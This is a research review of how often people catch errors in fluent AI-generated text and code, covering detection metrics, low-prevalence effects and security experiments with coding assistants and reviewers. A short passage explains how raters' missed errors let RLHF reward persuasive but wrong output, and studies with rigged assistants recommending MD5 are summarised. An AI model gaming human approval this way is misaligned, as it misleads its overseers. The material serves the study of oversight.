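# How well people detect errors in fluent AI-generated code and text

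## What counts as detecting an error, and how it is measured

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, produce prose and code that read like a competent person's work but are sometimes wrong. Usually, the safeguard is that a person reviews the output before publishing it, acting on it or adding it to a program. Researchers in software engineering, psychology and medicine have tried to measure how often that person notices the errors.

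In May 2024, Google researchers posted a preprint introducing Med-Gemini, an AI model for healthcare. In one example, the model identified an "old left basilar ganglia infarct" on a brain scan, as Futurism's *Heads, Shoulders, Knees, and Basilar Ganglia* recounts. An infarct is tissue that has died for lack of blood. The brain has basal ganglia and a basilar artery, but no basilar ganglia. The term also appeared in a Google blog post, according to *Incident 1164* in the AI Incident Database, a public record of AI failures. More than a year passed before a neurologist, Bryan Moore, pointed out the mistake to The Verge, a technology news site. Google reportedly corrected the blog post without comment and later called the term a typo.

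So people who know anatomy can miss a wrong phrase that sounds anatomical. But we can't calculate a detection rate from this case, because nobody knows how many people read the line carefully, how many noticed the error and said nothing, or how many correct scan readings the same people would have doubted.

### The rates, and why accuracy can mislead

To calculate detection rates, researchers give a checker a batch of outputs, some right and some wrong. They compare each verdict with a ground truth, an independent standard used to determine whether an output is wrong, such as a full test suite or a case-law database.

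- The detection rate, D, is the share of wrong outputs, or of known errors, that the checker identifies as wrong.
- The false acceptance rate is the share of wrong outputs that the checker judges correct. It equals 1 − D.
- The false alarm rate, F, is the share of correct outputs that the checker judges wrong.
- Error prevalence, p, is the share of the outputs under review that are wrong.
- Accuracy is the share of all judgments, on right and wrong outputs together, that are correct.

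The names of these measures vary between fields. Psychologists call D the hit rate and 1 − D the miss rate. Some papers call the false acceptance rate the false positive rate because they treat "correct" as the positive verdict. Radiologists call the same kind of mistake a false negative, because their positive finding is a tumour.

Accuracy follows from the other quantities:

accuracy = p × D + (1 − p) × (1 − F)

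If a checker with a 60% detection rate and a 10% false alarm rate reviews 200 outputs, 40 of which are wrong, it catches 24 of the errors and wrongly flags 16 of the 160 correct outputs. Its judgments are right for 168 of the 200 outputs, or 84%, while accepting every output unread would give 80%. If only 10 of the 200 outputs were wrong, the same rates would give the checker 88.5% accuracy, below the 95% from accepting everything.

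| | 40 of 200 wrong | 10 of 200 wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Errors caught | 24 | 6 |
| Errors accepted | 16 | 4 |
| Correct outputs wrongly flagged | 16 | 19 |
| Correct outputs passed | 144 | 171 |
| Accuracy of the checker | 84% | 88.5% |
| Accuracy of accepting everything | 80% | 95% |

In the right-hand column, the person who reads nothing scores higher on accuracy than the person who reads everything, despite having a detection rate of zero. Accuracy alone can therefore hide a complete failure to detect errors. With these rates, the checker has the higher accuracy only when prevalence exceeds F / (D + F), which is one output in seven. The checker in the right-hand column still reduces the number of errors that get through from ten to four, while making 19 needless queries. Accuracy treats a needless query and an accepted error as equally bad, which they are not in a hospital or a court.

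The detection rate can mislead too, since a checker who rejects everything detects every error. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study in which language models rather than people do the overseeing, illustrates its terms with a hit rate of 99% and a false alarm rate of 58%. If 20% of outputs were wrong, those rates would give an accuracy of about 53%. The study also adds a stricter measure, the "right-reason hit", which counts a rejection only if the overseer names the criterion that the output violated. The same precaution makes sense with human checkers, because a reviewer who rejects a faulty program but complains only about its variable names has not found the error.

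Signal detection theory, a framework from the psychology of perception, separates skill from suspicion. It replaces D and F with two other numbers. Sensitivity, written d′, is how well the checker tells wrong outputs from right ones; the criterion, c, is how much evidence the checker wants before calling something wrong. With z standing for the function that converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve,

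d′ = z(D) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(D) + z(F)]

The checker in the example has a d′ of about 1.53 and a c of about 0.51. A positive c means the checker leans towards accepting items. Two checkers with the same d′ can have quite different detection rates, which matters once errors are scarce.

### When errors are rare

The table assumes that the checker's rates stay the same as prevalence falls. Experiments on visual search give reason to doubt this, because observers miss rare targets more often than common ones, which is called the low-prevalence effect. In a 2005 *Nature* study by Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, observers searched cluttered displays somewhat like those that airport baggage screeners see. They missed 7% of the targets when half the displays contained one, and 30% when one display in a hundred did.

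Researchers still dispute why people miss more targets when targets are rare. Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, asked twenty young adults to look for a tool among pictures of toys, clothing, birds and fruit. Half of them did the ordinary task, and missed 10% of the tools when 50% of the displays contained one, 19% when 10% did, and 31% when 2% did. The other half could press a key to reverse their previous answer. They missed 4%, 10% and 10%, and the differences were no longer statistically significant. Fleck and Mitroff concluded that people had often seen the rare tool but answered too fast. If haste were the only cause, the effect would matter little to people who spend minutes on a page. Fleck and Mitroff also doubted that the effect explained the misses of radiologists, who spend 30 to 90 seconds on a scan.

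Later evidence from a working hospital points the other way. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) inserted 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the normal workload of 14 specialist radiologists over nine months, keeping cancers at about 1% of cases. The radiologists missed 30% of the inserted cancers. Six of them later read all 100 cases in one laboratory session, where half the cases were cancers, and missed 12%. All six found seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic. The clinic and the laboratory differed in more than prevalence, a weakness that Evans and colleagues acknowledge and could not avoid, but the clinic results come from experts doing their real job at their own pace.

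Pooled results suggest that when targets are rare, checkers raise their threshold for reporting one, but their ability to tell targets from non-targets (their sensitivity) changes little. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications and found a large shift towards answering "absent" when targets were rare (a standardised difference of 1.80), with no reliable change in sensitivity. Smaller studies tended to report bigger shifts, so publication bias may inflate the figure. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* proposes a newer explanation, that searchers disengage from the task more often when targets are rare.

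Raising the criterion can increase accuracy even though the checker catches fewer errors. If the checker with a d′ of 1.53 moves the criterion from 0.51 to 1.0, the detection rate drops from 60% to about 41% and the false alarm rate from 10% to about 4%. In the batch with ten errors, accuracy rises from 88.5% to about 93%.

Applying these findings to text and code is an inference, except where a study varies the share of wrong outputs and counts what people catch. Looking for a flaw in an argument differs from looking for a hammer among toys. Caruso and colleagues also found that the shift was larger when observers learned after every trial whether they had been right, and someone reviewing a report seldom learns that. But the shift may occur without feedback if people already expect errors to be rare. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin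 and colleagues, 2026) analysed an experiment in which students sorted images of blood cells into cancerous and healthy. The students got no feedback in the main part, but the experimenters told them the proportions in advance. When 10% of the cells were cancerous, students missed 51.1% of the cancerous ones on average. Taking a majority vote of seven students raised the miss rate, because voting amplifies whatever most voters get wrong.

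The closest observation for AI-written code comes from *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), which studied people working with coding agents, AI systems that write and run programs for a user. Participants caught silent defects, which produce no error message, more often directly after a failure they could see. A single correct interaction between the failure and the defect weakened this advantage. This fits the idea that a run of good outputs makes people less vigilant. However, the finding concerns the order of events and doesn't show how a lower overall error rate would affect detection.

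### Kinds of error

A detection rate also depends on where the errors came from. Some errors are seeded, meaning the experimenters put them in the material on purpose, and others are natural, meaning the AI system made them. Experimenters know how many seeded errors there are and where, so they have the correct denominator for the detection rate. But the mistakes people invent may be easier or harder to spot than the ones a model really makes. Natural errors avoid this problem, though somebody has to find them first. If the ground truth comes from human reading, an error that nobody notices counts as correct output, and the measured detection rate comes out too high. The mammogram study suggests a solution, which is to collect real errors, confirm them independently, and then plant them in ordinary work, although this was laborious even for 100 cases.

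A reader with the right knowledge can see some errors on the page, such as "basilar ganglia" or a program that divides by a number which an earlier line has set to zero. Other errors can't be detected from the output alone. *Waved Through*, Voss's essay on code review, gives an example that predates language models. In 2013 David Kriesel copied some building plans on a Xerox machine, and the copies showed different room areas. To save space, the machine stored a single version of image patches that looked alike, and this replaced sixes with eights. The eights were clean and well formed, so nobody could have found the fault without checking the original.

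A fabricated citation refers to a court case, paper or other source that does not exist. A made-up case name has the same form as a real one, so a lawyer has to search a database to tell them apart, and lawyers who skipped that step have put invented case law before judges. The detection rate for errors like these measures whether people looked more than how well they read. It will be near zero in an experiment that forbids outside sources, and may be much higher in one that supplies a search box and plenty of time. Code falls somewhere in between, since a reviewer can often run the program, but a test exposes only the faults it triggers.

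### Questions that sound similar

Studies of people and AI text often use authorship tests, which measure whether people can tell machine-written from human-written text. Finding errors is a different task, and success at one implies little about the other. Google's preprint presented the scan reading as the model's work, so readers knew a model had written it, yet the error remained. Conversely, a reader who cannot tell a model's prose from a person's may still spot a wrong date in either.

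Other studies measure reliance, meaning how far people use or follow what an AI system gives them. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026), for example, tests whether people use an AI tool less as it makes more errors. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) reviews studies in which people worked with AI advice that was sometimes wrong, on tasks from nutrition decisions to solving mazes, and sorts them by whether they recorded scepticism, verification or reliance. How much people rely on a tool may not reflect how many of its errors they notice. Someone may stop using a tool after one glaring error and miss four subtle ones, or notice all five and keep using it because it is quick.

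*Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,503 people in the United States in May 2025. About 75% of those who answered a question on checking said they check AI output at least some of the time. Self-reports like these can't give a detection rate either, because they don't count the errors present or the errors found.

### Fluency and automation bias

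One recurring explanation for missed errors is fluency, meaning how smooth, well-formed and confident an output reads, whether or not it is correct. In *Why reviewing AI-generated code is devilishly hard*, Spinellis (2026) argues that human programmers go wrong in many ways, such as slips, overload or a misread specification, and that a reviewer who thinks differently can often see the resulting fault. A language model builds its output from probable continuations, so its faulty code tends to look plausible too. This account of the mechanism is reasonable, but it comes with no detection rates, and text that is probable for a model may not convince a given expert.

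Automation bias, by contrast, is the checker's tendency to accept a machine's output with less checking than they otherwise would. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes two forms from older research on automated systems in aviation and monitoring: acting on incorrect advice and overlooking problems that the system failed to flag. Spinellis applies these to code review as errors of commission, such as accepting a duplicated routine, and errors of omission, such as not noticing that a test is missing. Omissions are awkward to measure because there is no faulty line for the reviewer to point at, so experimenters have to decide in advance what a complete answer would contain.

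An experiment can separate the effect of fluency from that of automation bias. Researchers measure the effect of fluency by changing the style while keeping the error and the stated source the same. They measure automation bias by giving all readers the same text but telling some that a machine wrote it and others that a person did. Comparing AI output with human work changes the style and the stated source together, and usually the kind of error too.

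### Why missed errors matter for training

Human judgments of AI output also shape the systems that produce it. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, trains a model to produce outputs that people, or a model of their ratings, approve of. If the raters miss an error, training rewards it. In the worked example, raters approve 90% of correct answers and 40% of wrong ones, so correct answers earn more on average and training favours them. But a change in style that raised the approval of wrong answers from 40% to 70% would also earn a higher reward, without making any answer more correct. Researchers have since tested whether training really pushes models that way. Something similar can happen in simpler systems. Epping and colleagues warn that annotators' bias against reporting rare cells can pass through the labels into image classifiers trained on them, and their classifiers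 detected rare cells better after they corrected the labels for this bias. That correction relied on images whose true answer was already known, whereas raters who judge a long report or an unfamiliar program often have no such answer.

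## Programming experiments: do people using an AI assistant notice insecure code?

Programmers who use an AI assistant are the first to check its code. Security flaws are hard for them to catch because a program can do everything they asked for and still let an attacker in. Several research groups have given programmers security-sensitive tasks, let some of them use an assistant, and inspected the code they submitted.

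### Five tasks, with and without an assistant

*Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* (Perry, Srivastava and colleagues, 2023) compared 33 people who could query an AI assistant with 14 who could not. About two thirds of the 47 participants were undergraduates and 15% were professionals. The assistant ran on codex-davinci-002, an OpenAI model since replaced by newer ones. Participants had up to two hours, could use the web freely, and knew that the problems were about security. The researchers set six tasks but dropped one because its wording was too vague.

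In each pair of figures in the table, the first is the percentage for assistant users and the second is for the control group. The remaining answers were partly secure, or the raters could not judge them. A few of the "secure" answers did not do what the task asked.

| Task | Correct | Secure | Insecure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encrypt and decrypt a string (Python) | 67 / 79 | 21 / 43 | 52 / 14 |
| Sign a message (Python) | 55 / 64 | 3 / 21 | 0 / 0 |
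| Open files only inside one directory (Python) | 45 / 36 | 12 / 29 | 73 / 50 |
| Add a row to a database (JavaScript) | 52 / 64 | 36 / 50 | 36 / 21 |
| Write a number with commas (C) | 15 / 21 | 21 / 14 | 33 / 43 |

Assistant users gave fewer secure answers on every task except the one in C. But the control group was so small that each person accounts for seven percentage points. In the database task, the insecure answers put whatever name a user typed straight into a database command, so an attacker could type a command instead of a name. In their text, Perry and colleagues say that 7% of the control group gave such answers, and they report a significant difference (p = 0.041, where p is the probability of a gap at least this large if the assistant made no difference). Their own breakdown lists 21%, which is three people instead of one, and with three the same test gives a p of about 0.3.

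In a regression across all five tasks, adjusted for security training, student status and years of programming, the assistant's effect fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.056). The direction of the effect is fairly consistent, but its size is uncertain.

### Encryption that runs but does not protect

For the encryption task, participants wrote one function to encrypt a string with a given key and another to decrypt it. One participant who used the assistant had been programming for 48 years and had taken a security class. The assistant gave him code that used AES, a standard cipher, in a mode called EAX. Encrypting in this mode produces the scrambled message and a short authentication tag computed with the key. The recipient recomputes the tag and rejects the message if it doesn't match the original. The assistant's code returned the scrambled message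 but discarded the tag. Because the code didn't return a tag, the participant assumed he didn't need one and submitted the code.

The obvious way to test such code is to encrypt a string, decrypt it and compare the result with the original, but this test succeeds with or without the tag. The fault matters only when somebody tampers with the message in transit. EAX combines the message bit by bit with a stream derived from the key, so flipping one bit of the encrypted text flips the same bit of the decrypted text. The characters "1" and "9" differ by a single bit in ASCII. An attacker who knows where the amount is can therefore change "pay 100" to "pay 900" without the key, and a decryption function that doesn't check the tag returns the altered text without an error.

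Perry and colleagues rated this answer only partially secure. The answers they rated insecure included substitution ciphers, which swap each letter for another. These ciphers pass the same test, though anyone can break them with pen and paper.

Other participants checked their code, but for the wrong property. One with 44 years of experience got a signing function from the assistant, added a missing import, wrote tests, and submitted the code when it passed them. The tests confirmed that the function signed messages but did not reveal that it used a poor source of random numbers. Another participant asked the assistant to refuse files outside a directory called "/safedir". The assistant's function checked that the path began with those characters, so it would accept "/safedir/../secrets", which leads out of the directory.

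### What people believed about their code

After each task, participants rated how strongly they agreed that they had solved it securely. Assistant users gave higher average ratings than the control group on every task, although their code was usually less secure. Among people whose encryption was insecure, the average rating was 3.5 with the assistant and 2.0 without it, but only two people in the control group had insecure encryption, according to the researchers' breakdown.

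On the file task, assistant users who gave insecure answers trusted the assistant to write secure code more than those who gave secure answers, with average ratings of 4.0 and 1.5. The gap was as wide on the signing task, but only one assistant user gave a secure answer there.

The more successful users treated the assistant's code as a draft. Perry and colleagues report that 87% of secure answers required significant edits to the assistant's output. On the encryption task, participants with security experience copied 9% of its outputs, compared with 22% for the others. On the database task the figures were 7% and 25%, but on the signing task the experienced participants copied slightly more than the others. Successful users also tended to give the assistant function declarations to complete or ask it for small helper functions. People who accepted the assistant's code often used its last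 answer as their next prompt, but those who ended up with a secure answer did this much less. Only 1% of prompts mentioned security.

These habits may reflect skill rather than cause safer code. People who changed the assistant's temperature, a setting for how much its output varies, wrote insecure encryption 20% of the time, compared with 70% for those who didn't. A higher temperature may have helped, but the researchers concede that people who explore settings may also be better programmers.

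### A smaller effect in C

*Lost at C* (Sandoval, Pearce and colleagues, 2022) had earlier found much less difference. The researchers gave 58 students a set of basic tests and two weeks to write 11 functions for a shopping list in C, a language in which programmers manage memory by hand and small mistakes can be exploitable. Half the students got inline suggestions from code-cushman-001, a smaller OpenAI model.

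One student accepted a suggestion that wrote an item's description into a fixed-size block of memory. The suggestion used "sprintf", a C function that does not check whether the text fits, where "snprintf" with a length limit would have been safe. The code passed the basic tests, but a very long item name would have run past the end of the block and overwritten the memory after it.

Three of the researchers spent 22 hours reading the submissions together, without knowing who had used the assistant. Counting only bug types on a standard list of the 25 most dangerous, they found 290 bugs in the control group's 139 compiling functions and 451 in the assisted group's 204. The control group averaged 2.09 bugs per function and the assisted group 2.21, about 6% more. But per line of code, the assisted students had up to 22% fewer bugs.

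The paper's best-known figure is that assisted students wrote severe bugs at a rate no more than 10% above the control group. The 10% is a tolerance that Sandoval and colleagues borrowed from medical trials, not a measured increase or a confidence interval. They tested whether they could rule out a larger increase in severe bugs per line. They could for functions that compiled (p = 0.04), but narrowly could not, at the usual 5% level, for functions that also passed the tests (p = 0.06). Functions that pass the tests are more likely to end up in use.

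The programming language may explain the two experiments' different results better than the choice of participants does, since both relied heavily on students. Perry and colleagues also found no clear harm on their one task in C. In *Does AI Make You Write Insecure Code?*, a retrospective on the shopping-list study, Sandoval (2026) argues that "C punishes everyone", so both groups write so many bugs that the assistant's effect is hard to see. He adds that the answer could flip for a web application, where the typical flaws are different, and that code no worse than the control group's can still be unsafe.

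The two studies also measured security differently. Perry's team judged whether a whole answer was secure, so one bad choice of library could make it fail. Sandoval's team counted bugs, and nearly everyone forgot a null-pointer check somewhere, which added to the total in both groups. The assistant in Perry's study wrote a solution on request, often choosing the cipher or library, while the one in Sandoval's suggested a few lines at a time within a design the researchers had fixed.

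### Professionals with GitHub Copilot

In *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage* (2026), Mousavi, Islam and colleagues gave 44 professional developers two Java tasks each, one with GitHub Copilot, running OpenAI's GPT-4o, and one without. One task was to open an encrypted connection to a server. The other was to let a desktop program read a user's Gmail inbox through OAuth, a protocol that grants access without sharing the user's password. The developers had two hours and knew that the researchers would judge their code on security as well as function.

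On the Gmail task, 20 of 22 developers with Copilot produced working code, compared with 10 of 22 without it, and they took 23 minutes on average instead of 62. But none of the solutions the researchers analysed was fully secure, with or without Copilot. On the connection task, for example, nobody verified that the server's certificate belonged to the server they meant to reach. Without that check, an attacker with a valid certificate for another site can pose as the server, and the program connects as usual.

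Seven developers mentioned security in their prompts to Copilot, but five of them had only copied a sentence from the task description. One of the other two asked Copilot to review working code for security problems, received several recommendations, and left the task without acting on them. The second told Copilot to act as a security expert and got code that accepted any certificate. Copilot fixed this fault when asked to double-check.

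Mousavi and colleagues then added a request for a security review to the end of 38 saved chats. Copilot corrected 13 of 14 cases of an outdated or unspecified encryption protocol, but only 42% of the missing server checks. On the Gmail task, it missed several flaws. Almost none of the participants had asked for a security review themselves, although doing so could have fixed some of the flaws.

Every connection solution had a flaw, but only three of the 22 developers without Copilot and one of the 22 with it said that their solution was not secure. If we treat each rating as a verdict on the whole program, the detection rates are about 14% and 5%. These rates are crude because a developer could be neutral, or suspect a problem without knowing where it was, and because there were no secure solutions from which to calculate a false alarm rate. Mousavi and colleagues found no significant effect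 of Copilot on these ratings, so developers were overconfident about security with or without it. The finding by Perry's team that an assistant increases this overconfidence still rests mostly on one small experiment.

Developers sound warier of AI-generated code in surveys. *My Code Is Less Secure with Gen AI* (Kudriavtseva, Hotak and Gadyatskaya, 2025) reports a survey of 105 developers, including students and hobbyists, in which only about a quarter expressed confidence in AI-generated code. Senior developers tended to think they wrote less secure code with AI tools, while beginners tended to think they wrote more secure code. The survey did not test whether either group was right.

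### Newer assistants and coding agents

In a larger experiment, code written with an assistant was slightly more secure on average, but the differences were not significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Jost, Horstmann and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security*, had 159 developers, most of them freelancers, build the login and link-saving parts of a website with the free version of Google's Gemini, the paid version or no AI. Among the 138 whose code worked, the average security score out of 5 was 2.07 with free Gemini, 2.26 with paid Gemini and 1.81 without AI.

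The Gemini groups wrote more secure code than the control group in some areas but not others. About 40% of the control group stored passwords insecurely, compared with 17% and 20% of the Gemini groups. But between 93% and 96% of every group left the site open to cross-site request forgery, in which another website makes a logged-in user's browser send a request the user never intended. All of the developers had been told to pay attention to security. Developers with more years of programming experience tended to score better, but those with previous security experience did not.

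Instructions can strongly affect whether people attempt security at all. *The AI tool can't make it any worse* (Yardim, Serafini and colleagues, 2026) reports data from 2023 and 2024 on 21 students and 80 freelancers who were asked to write code that stores passwords. Among the freelancers, an explicit instruction to store the password securely raised security scores significantly. Of the students, 14 said they did not trust AI suggestions on security, but only two checked every snippet before using it. ChatGPT suggested a suitable method of protecting passwords to one student, who adopted everything in the answer except that method. He later said he would have stored the password securely if the task had been for a company.

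Coding agents write whole features, so the user types less. Bappy, Hossain and colleagues (2026), in *From Preventive to Reactive*, watched 14 professional engineers work with Gemini CLI, an agent running Gemini 2.5 Pro, shortly after interviewing them about security. The paper's main account is that all 14 left security out of their first prompt, though one passage puts the number at 12.

Two of the 14 engineers raised security problems that the task had not mentioned. One immediately saw that the agent's code for updating a profile took the user's identity from the request itself, so anyone could edit anyone else's profile. The other asked the agent whether any security concerns remained, and its answer included a kind of attack that he admitted he had not thought of. The other 12 either did not review for security or accepted code that still had vulnerabilities. The two who caught something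 had entered the profession at different stages of AI adoption, and years of experience did not predict who would miss the problems, though with 14 people only a very strong pattern would have shown up. One engineer said the result was good enough for the study but would not have been for his job.

*Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (2025), a benchmark of coding agents on realistic tasks, found exploitable vulnerabilities in more than 70% of the code that worked as intended. The figure is for code that no one had reviewed, and agents have improved since.

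### Why finished code gives no detection rate

Nearly all of these experiments grade the code that people hand in, which mixes the assistant's mistakes with the user's failure to notice them. Let e be the share of the assistant's solutions that are insecure, D the share of those that the user detects and repairs, and b the share of sound solutions that the user spoils. Then

insecure share of finished code = e × (1 − D) + (1 − e) × b

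The share of finished code that is insecure doesn't show how many of the assistant's errors users caught. If 40% is insecure and users added no flaws of their own, the assistant may have been wrong 40% of the time with users catching nothing, or 80% of the time with users catching half. A better model can also lower the insecure share while its users become less attentive. The Gemini results are therefore not evidence that people now notice more than they did with Codex. Counts of flaws in published repositories have the same problem.

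Even D, as defined here, combines noticing with acting. It leaves out the developer who learned of a problem by asking Copilot for a review but then ignored the review. It can also include someone who deletes a flawed suggestion because it's in the wrong style, without noticing the flaw.

Programmers can reject an insecure suggestion without noticing the flaw. *Lost at C*, by Sandoval and colleagues, traced one memory bug, an unsafe way of storing an item's name, through the sessions of 24 students who used an AI assistant. The paper's figures add up to 230 suggestions containing the bug, of which the students accepted only 53, or 23%. Most of the rejections can't have been detections, because all 24 students had the bug in their final file, and several had typed it themselves before the assistant first suggested it. Suggestions appeared whenever a student paused, and students could reject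 one just by continuing to type.

Planting a known flaw in the assistant's answers comes closer to measuring whether people notice insecure code, because the researchers then know that e is 100% for that flaw. *Poisoned ChatGPT Finds Work for Idle Hands* used this method in 2023 with 30 experienced developers from three companies. According to Yardim and colleagues' summary, people who used the tampered chat-style tool put insecure code into their programs more often than people with a code-completion tool or no tool.

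Naiakshina, Yardim and Serafini (2025), in *Exploring the Impact of Intervention Methods on Developers’ Security Behavior*, ran a similar test with 76 freelancers and a password-storage task. They rigged the assistant to recommend MD5, a hash function long known to be unsafe for passwords. Among the developers warned about insecure AI recommendations, 32% still accepted the weak code, mistakenly thinking it secure and often saying they were confident in it. This false acceptance rate covers only one seeded error. Developers can also look up MD5 by name in seconds, which they can't do with a missing tag or an absent check.

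## Review experiments: how many bugs people find in finished code

A more direct way to measure detection is to ask people to review a finished program that contains a known error. This resembles code review on software teams, where a programmer other than the author usually reads and comments on a change before it is added to a shared program. The reviewer's comments show whether they noticed the error.

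### OpenAI's contractors

McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, tested contractors from the pool that rated ChatGPT's answers for RLHF, who reported a median of five years' experience with Python. They read a programming request and the code ChatGPT wrote in reply, then wrote a critique, taking a median of about 50 minutes. They could run the code, consult reference manuals and decline tasks. They declined only 4%, mostly because the task was broken or not in English.

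Contractors inserted subtle bugs into ChatGPT's code and described each one as if they had caught it in a review. In the paper's example, a user wants a function that makes a list of n lists. The original code creates n separate empty lists, while the edited code creates one empty list and repeats it n times. The two results look identical when printed, but in the edited version, adding an item to one list adds it to all of them.

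McAleese and colleagues also wanted the bugs to be hard to find. They gave the contractors an AI critic and asked them to check that it missed each new bug in at least one of three attempts. If the critic caught the bug all three times, the contractor was supposed to insert a subtler one. The researchers did not enforce this rule strictly, but they say it made the bugs noticeably harder to find, for themselves as well as for the AI.

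A second contractor then reviewed the edited code. Other contractors had the description of the bug and judged whether each critique mentioned it, without knowing who or what had written the critique. A vague complaint about the program therefore did not count as finding the bug.

The paper charts the contractors' detection rate but doesn't give the figure. McAleese and colleagues say that two AI critics caught "substantially more" of the seeded bugs than the contractors did. The critics were ChatGPT and CriticGPT, a model they had trained to find faults in code. They attribute most of the contractors' shortfall to three causes, in this order: the contractors wrote shorter reviews, they sometimes lacked knowledge the task required, such as familiarity with a particular Python library, and some of the bugs were very hard to spot.

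A critique that makes more claims is more likely to include the right one, so short reviews are at a disadvantage. The AI critics made more claims than people did, many of them wrong, and invented bugs and raised trivial complaints much more often. In signal detection terms, some of the AI's lead may come from a lower threshold for complaining rather than a better ability to detect bugs. The experiment can't separate these explanations because every program in it contained a known bug, so it gives no false alarm rate on sound code. When contractors edited a critique by CriticGPT, they wrote more comprehensive reviews than they did alone, with fewer invented bugs than CriticGPT produced on its own.

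The catch rate for seeded bugs, even if known exactly, doesn't measure how many of ChatGPT's own mistakes people notice. McAleese and colleagues also used a set of natural errors, which they describe as typically easier for people to spot, but a rater had already caught each of these errors once. Neither set includes natural errors that every rater missed, so the catch rate for all natural errors could be higher or lower than the rate for seeded ones.

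In a further test of missed errors, the researchers ran CriticGPT on a large number of ChatGPT training answers, mostly not code, that one contractor had rated "flawless". Where CriticGPT reported a problem, contractors reviewed the answer again with its critique. In 24% of these cases, they said CriticGPT had found a problem that substantially lowered the answer's rating. When second contractors rated "flawless" answers without a critique, they lowered the rating as much only 6% of the time. The 24% may be a little too high because contractors sometimes believe an invented problem, as OpenAI concedes in its summary of the research, *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024). It also covers only answers that CriticGPT had flagged. Still, the contractors confirmed many errors that an earlier rater had missed.

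The programs in this study were short, and each seeded bug could be pointed out in one place, whereas faults in larger programs can be spread across several files. OpenAI later wrote on its alignment blog that CriticGPT was designed for simpler tasks and wasn't suitable for deployment. OpenAI's newer code reviewer can search the whole project and run the code.

### Wrong answers to programming questions

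*Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?* (Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues, 2023) gives a figure for natural errors. The researchers took 517 questions from Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions, and put them to the free version of ChatGPT. It ran on GPT-3.5 at the time, and much stronger models have since replaced that one. The researchers spent about 216 hours checking the answers sentence by sentence against the accepted human answers, official documentation and other sources. They found incorrect information in 52% of the answers.

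Few of these errors would have stopped a program from running at all. Only 2% of the faults in ChatGPT's example code were syntax errors, which a computer reports immediately. Logic errors made up 48%, and 39% involved the wrong function or library, including some that did not exist. ChatGPT also often misunderstood the question and gave a reasonable answer to a different one.

Twelve people then judged a sample of the answers. Seven were graduate students, four were undergraduates and one was a professional software engineer. For each question they saw ChatGPT's answer and the human one, in random order and with the same formatting, and rated how correct each was. They could run code and search the web, but not consult Stack Overflow or ask ChatGPT. Each person had 20 minutes and got through about five questions on average, which is roughly two minutes per answer, including the ratings.

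The participants overlooked 39% of the wrong answers and so caught about 61%, based on a few dozen judgments by a small group. The short time made errors harder to catch, but it helped that errors were common, with ChatGPT wrong on five of the eight questions, and that the participants had an accepted answer to compare with each of ChatGPT's. Four of them said they did compare the two. A programmer who asks a chatbot for help usually has nothing to compare its answer with.

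Participants also guessed which answer ChatGPT had written, and were right 81% of the time. They relied on formal language, tidy structure and length. They still missed many of the errors in ChatGPT's answers.

When asked why they had believed a wrong answer, seven of the twelve participants mentioned explanations that seemed logical and insightful, or solutions that were thorough and easy to read. ChatGPT's wording was also more confident than that of human writers, with about 10% fewer tentative words, such as "perhaps", in a comparison of 2,000 further pairs of answers. It wrote phrases such as "this will certainly fix it", while people on Stack Overflow wrote "I guess" and warned more often about side effects.

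Kabir and colleagues conclude that articulate, comprehensive answers made people less alert to errors. That is plausible, but they did not test the same error in answers written in different styles, so their evidence is participants' own explanations after the fact. The effect of length is even less clear. The researchers judged 77% of ChatGPT's answers to be wordy, and participants rated ChatGPT's answers less concise than the human answers but about equally comprehensive. Wordiness itself doesn't seem to have impressed participants, although it may have left them less time to check the parts that mattered.

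### Security flaws in code written by people

People miss errors in human-written code too, and two online experiments led by Larissa Braz at the University of Zurich show how often. For *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?* (2021), Braz, Fregnan and colleagues asked 146 people, most of them software developers, to review about 140 lines of Java for managing employees' holidays. The researchers had planted an ordinary bug, of a kind reviewers often check for, and one of two security flaws, but did not mention security at first.

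One of the flaws was SQL injection, the well-known mistake behind the insecure answers to Perry and colleagues' database task. The other was a missing check on the number of extra days of holiday an employee was buying. The program accepted negative numbers, so an employee who entered minus five would receive money instead of paying. About half the reviewers found the ordinary bug. Of those who had the SQL injection in their code, 65% found it. Only 21% found the missing check, based on the counts in the paper's results rather than the 18% given in its text.

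After the review, the researchers told everyone that the code contained a vulnerability, without saying what kind, and let those who had missed it look again. Of those 80 people, 20 found it the second time. Eight of the people whose code had the missing check mistook the ordinary bug for the vulnerability.

In *Less is More*, Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022) tested the effect of instructions given before a review. They had 150 developers review 160 lines of Java that registered new website users. The code contained two flaws. When a database error occurred, the program wrote the failed command to a log file, including the user's email address and unencrypted password. It also protected stored passwords with MD5, the outdated hash function that Naiakshina and colleagues later had their rigged assistant recommend. One group received no special instructions, and another learned that the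 researchers were interested in security.

| Planted flaw | Found with no mention of security | Found when told to look |
|---|---|---|
| SQL injection (2021) | 65% | 81% |
| No check for negative numbers (2021) | 21% | 32% |
| Password written to a log (2022) | 3% | 46% |
| Use of MD5 (2022) | 21% | 61% |

For the 2021 flaws, the right-hand column includes everyone who had found the flaw by the end of the second look. For the 2022 flaws, the two columns come from separate groups of people.

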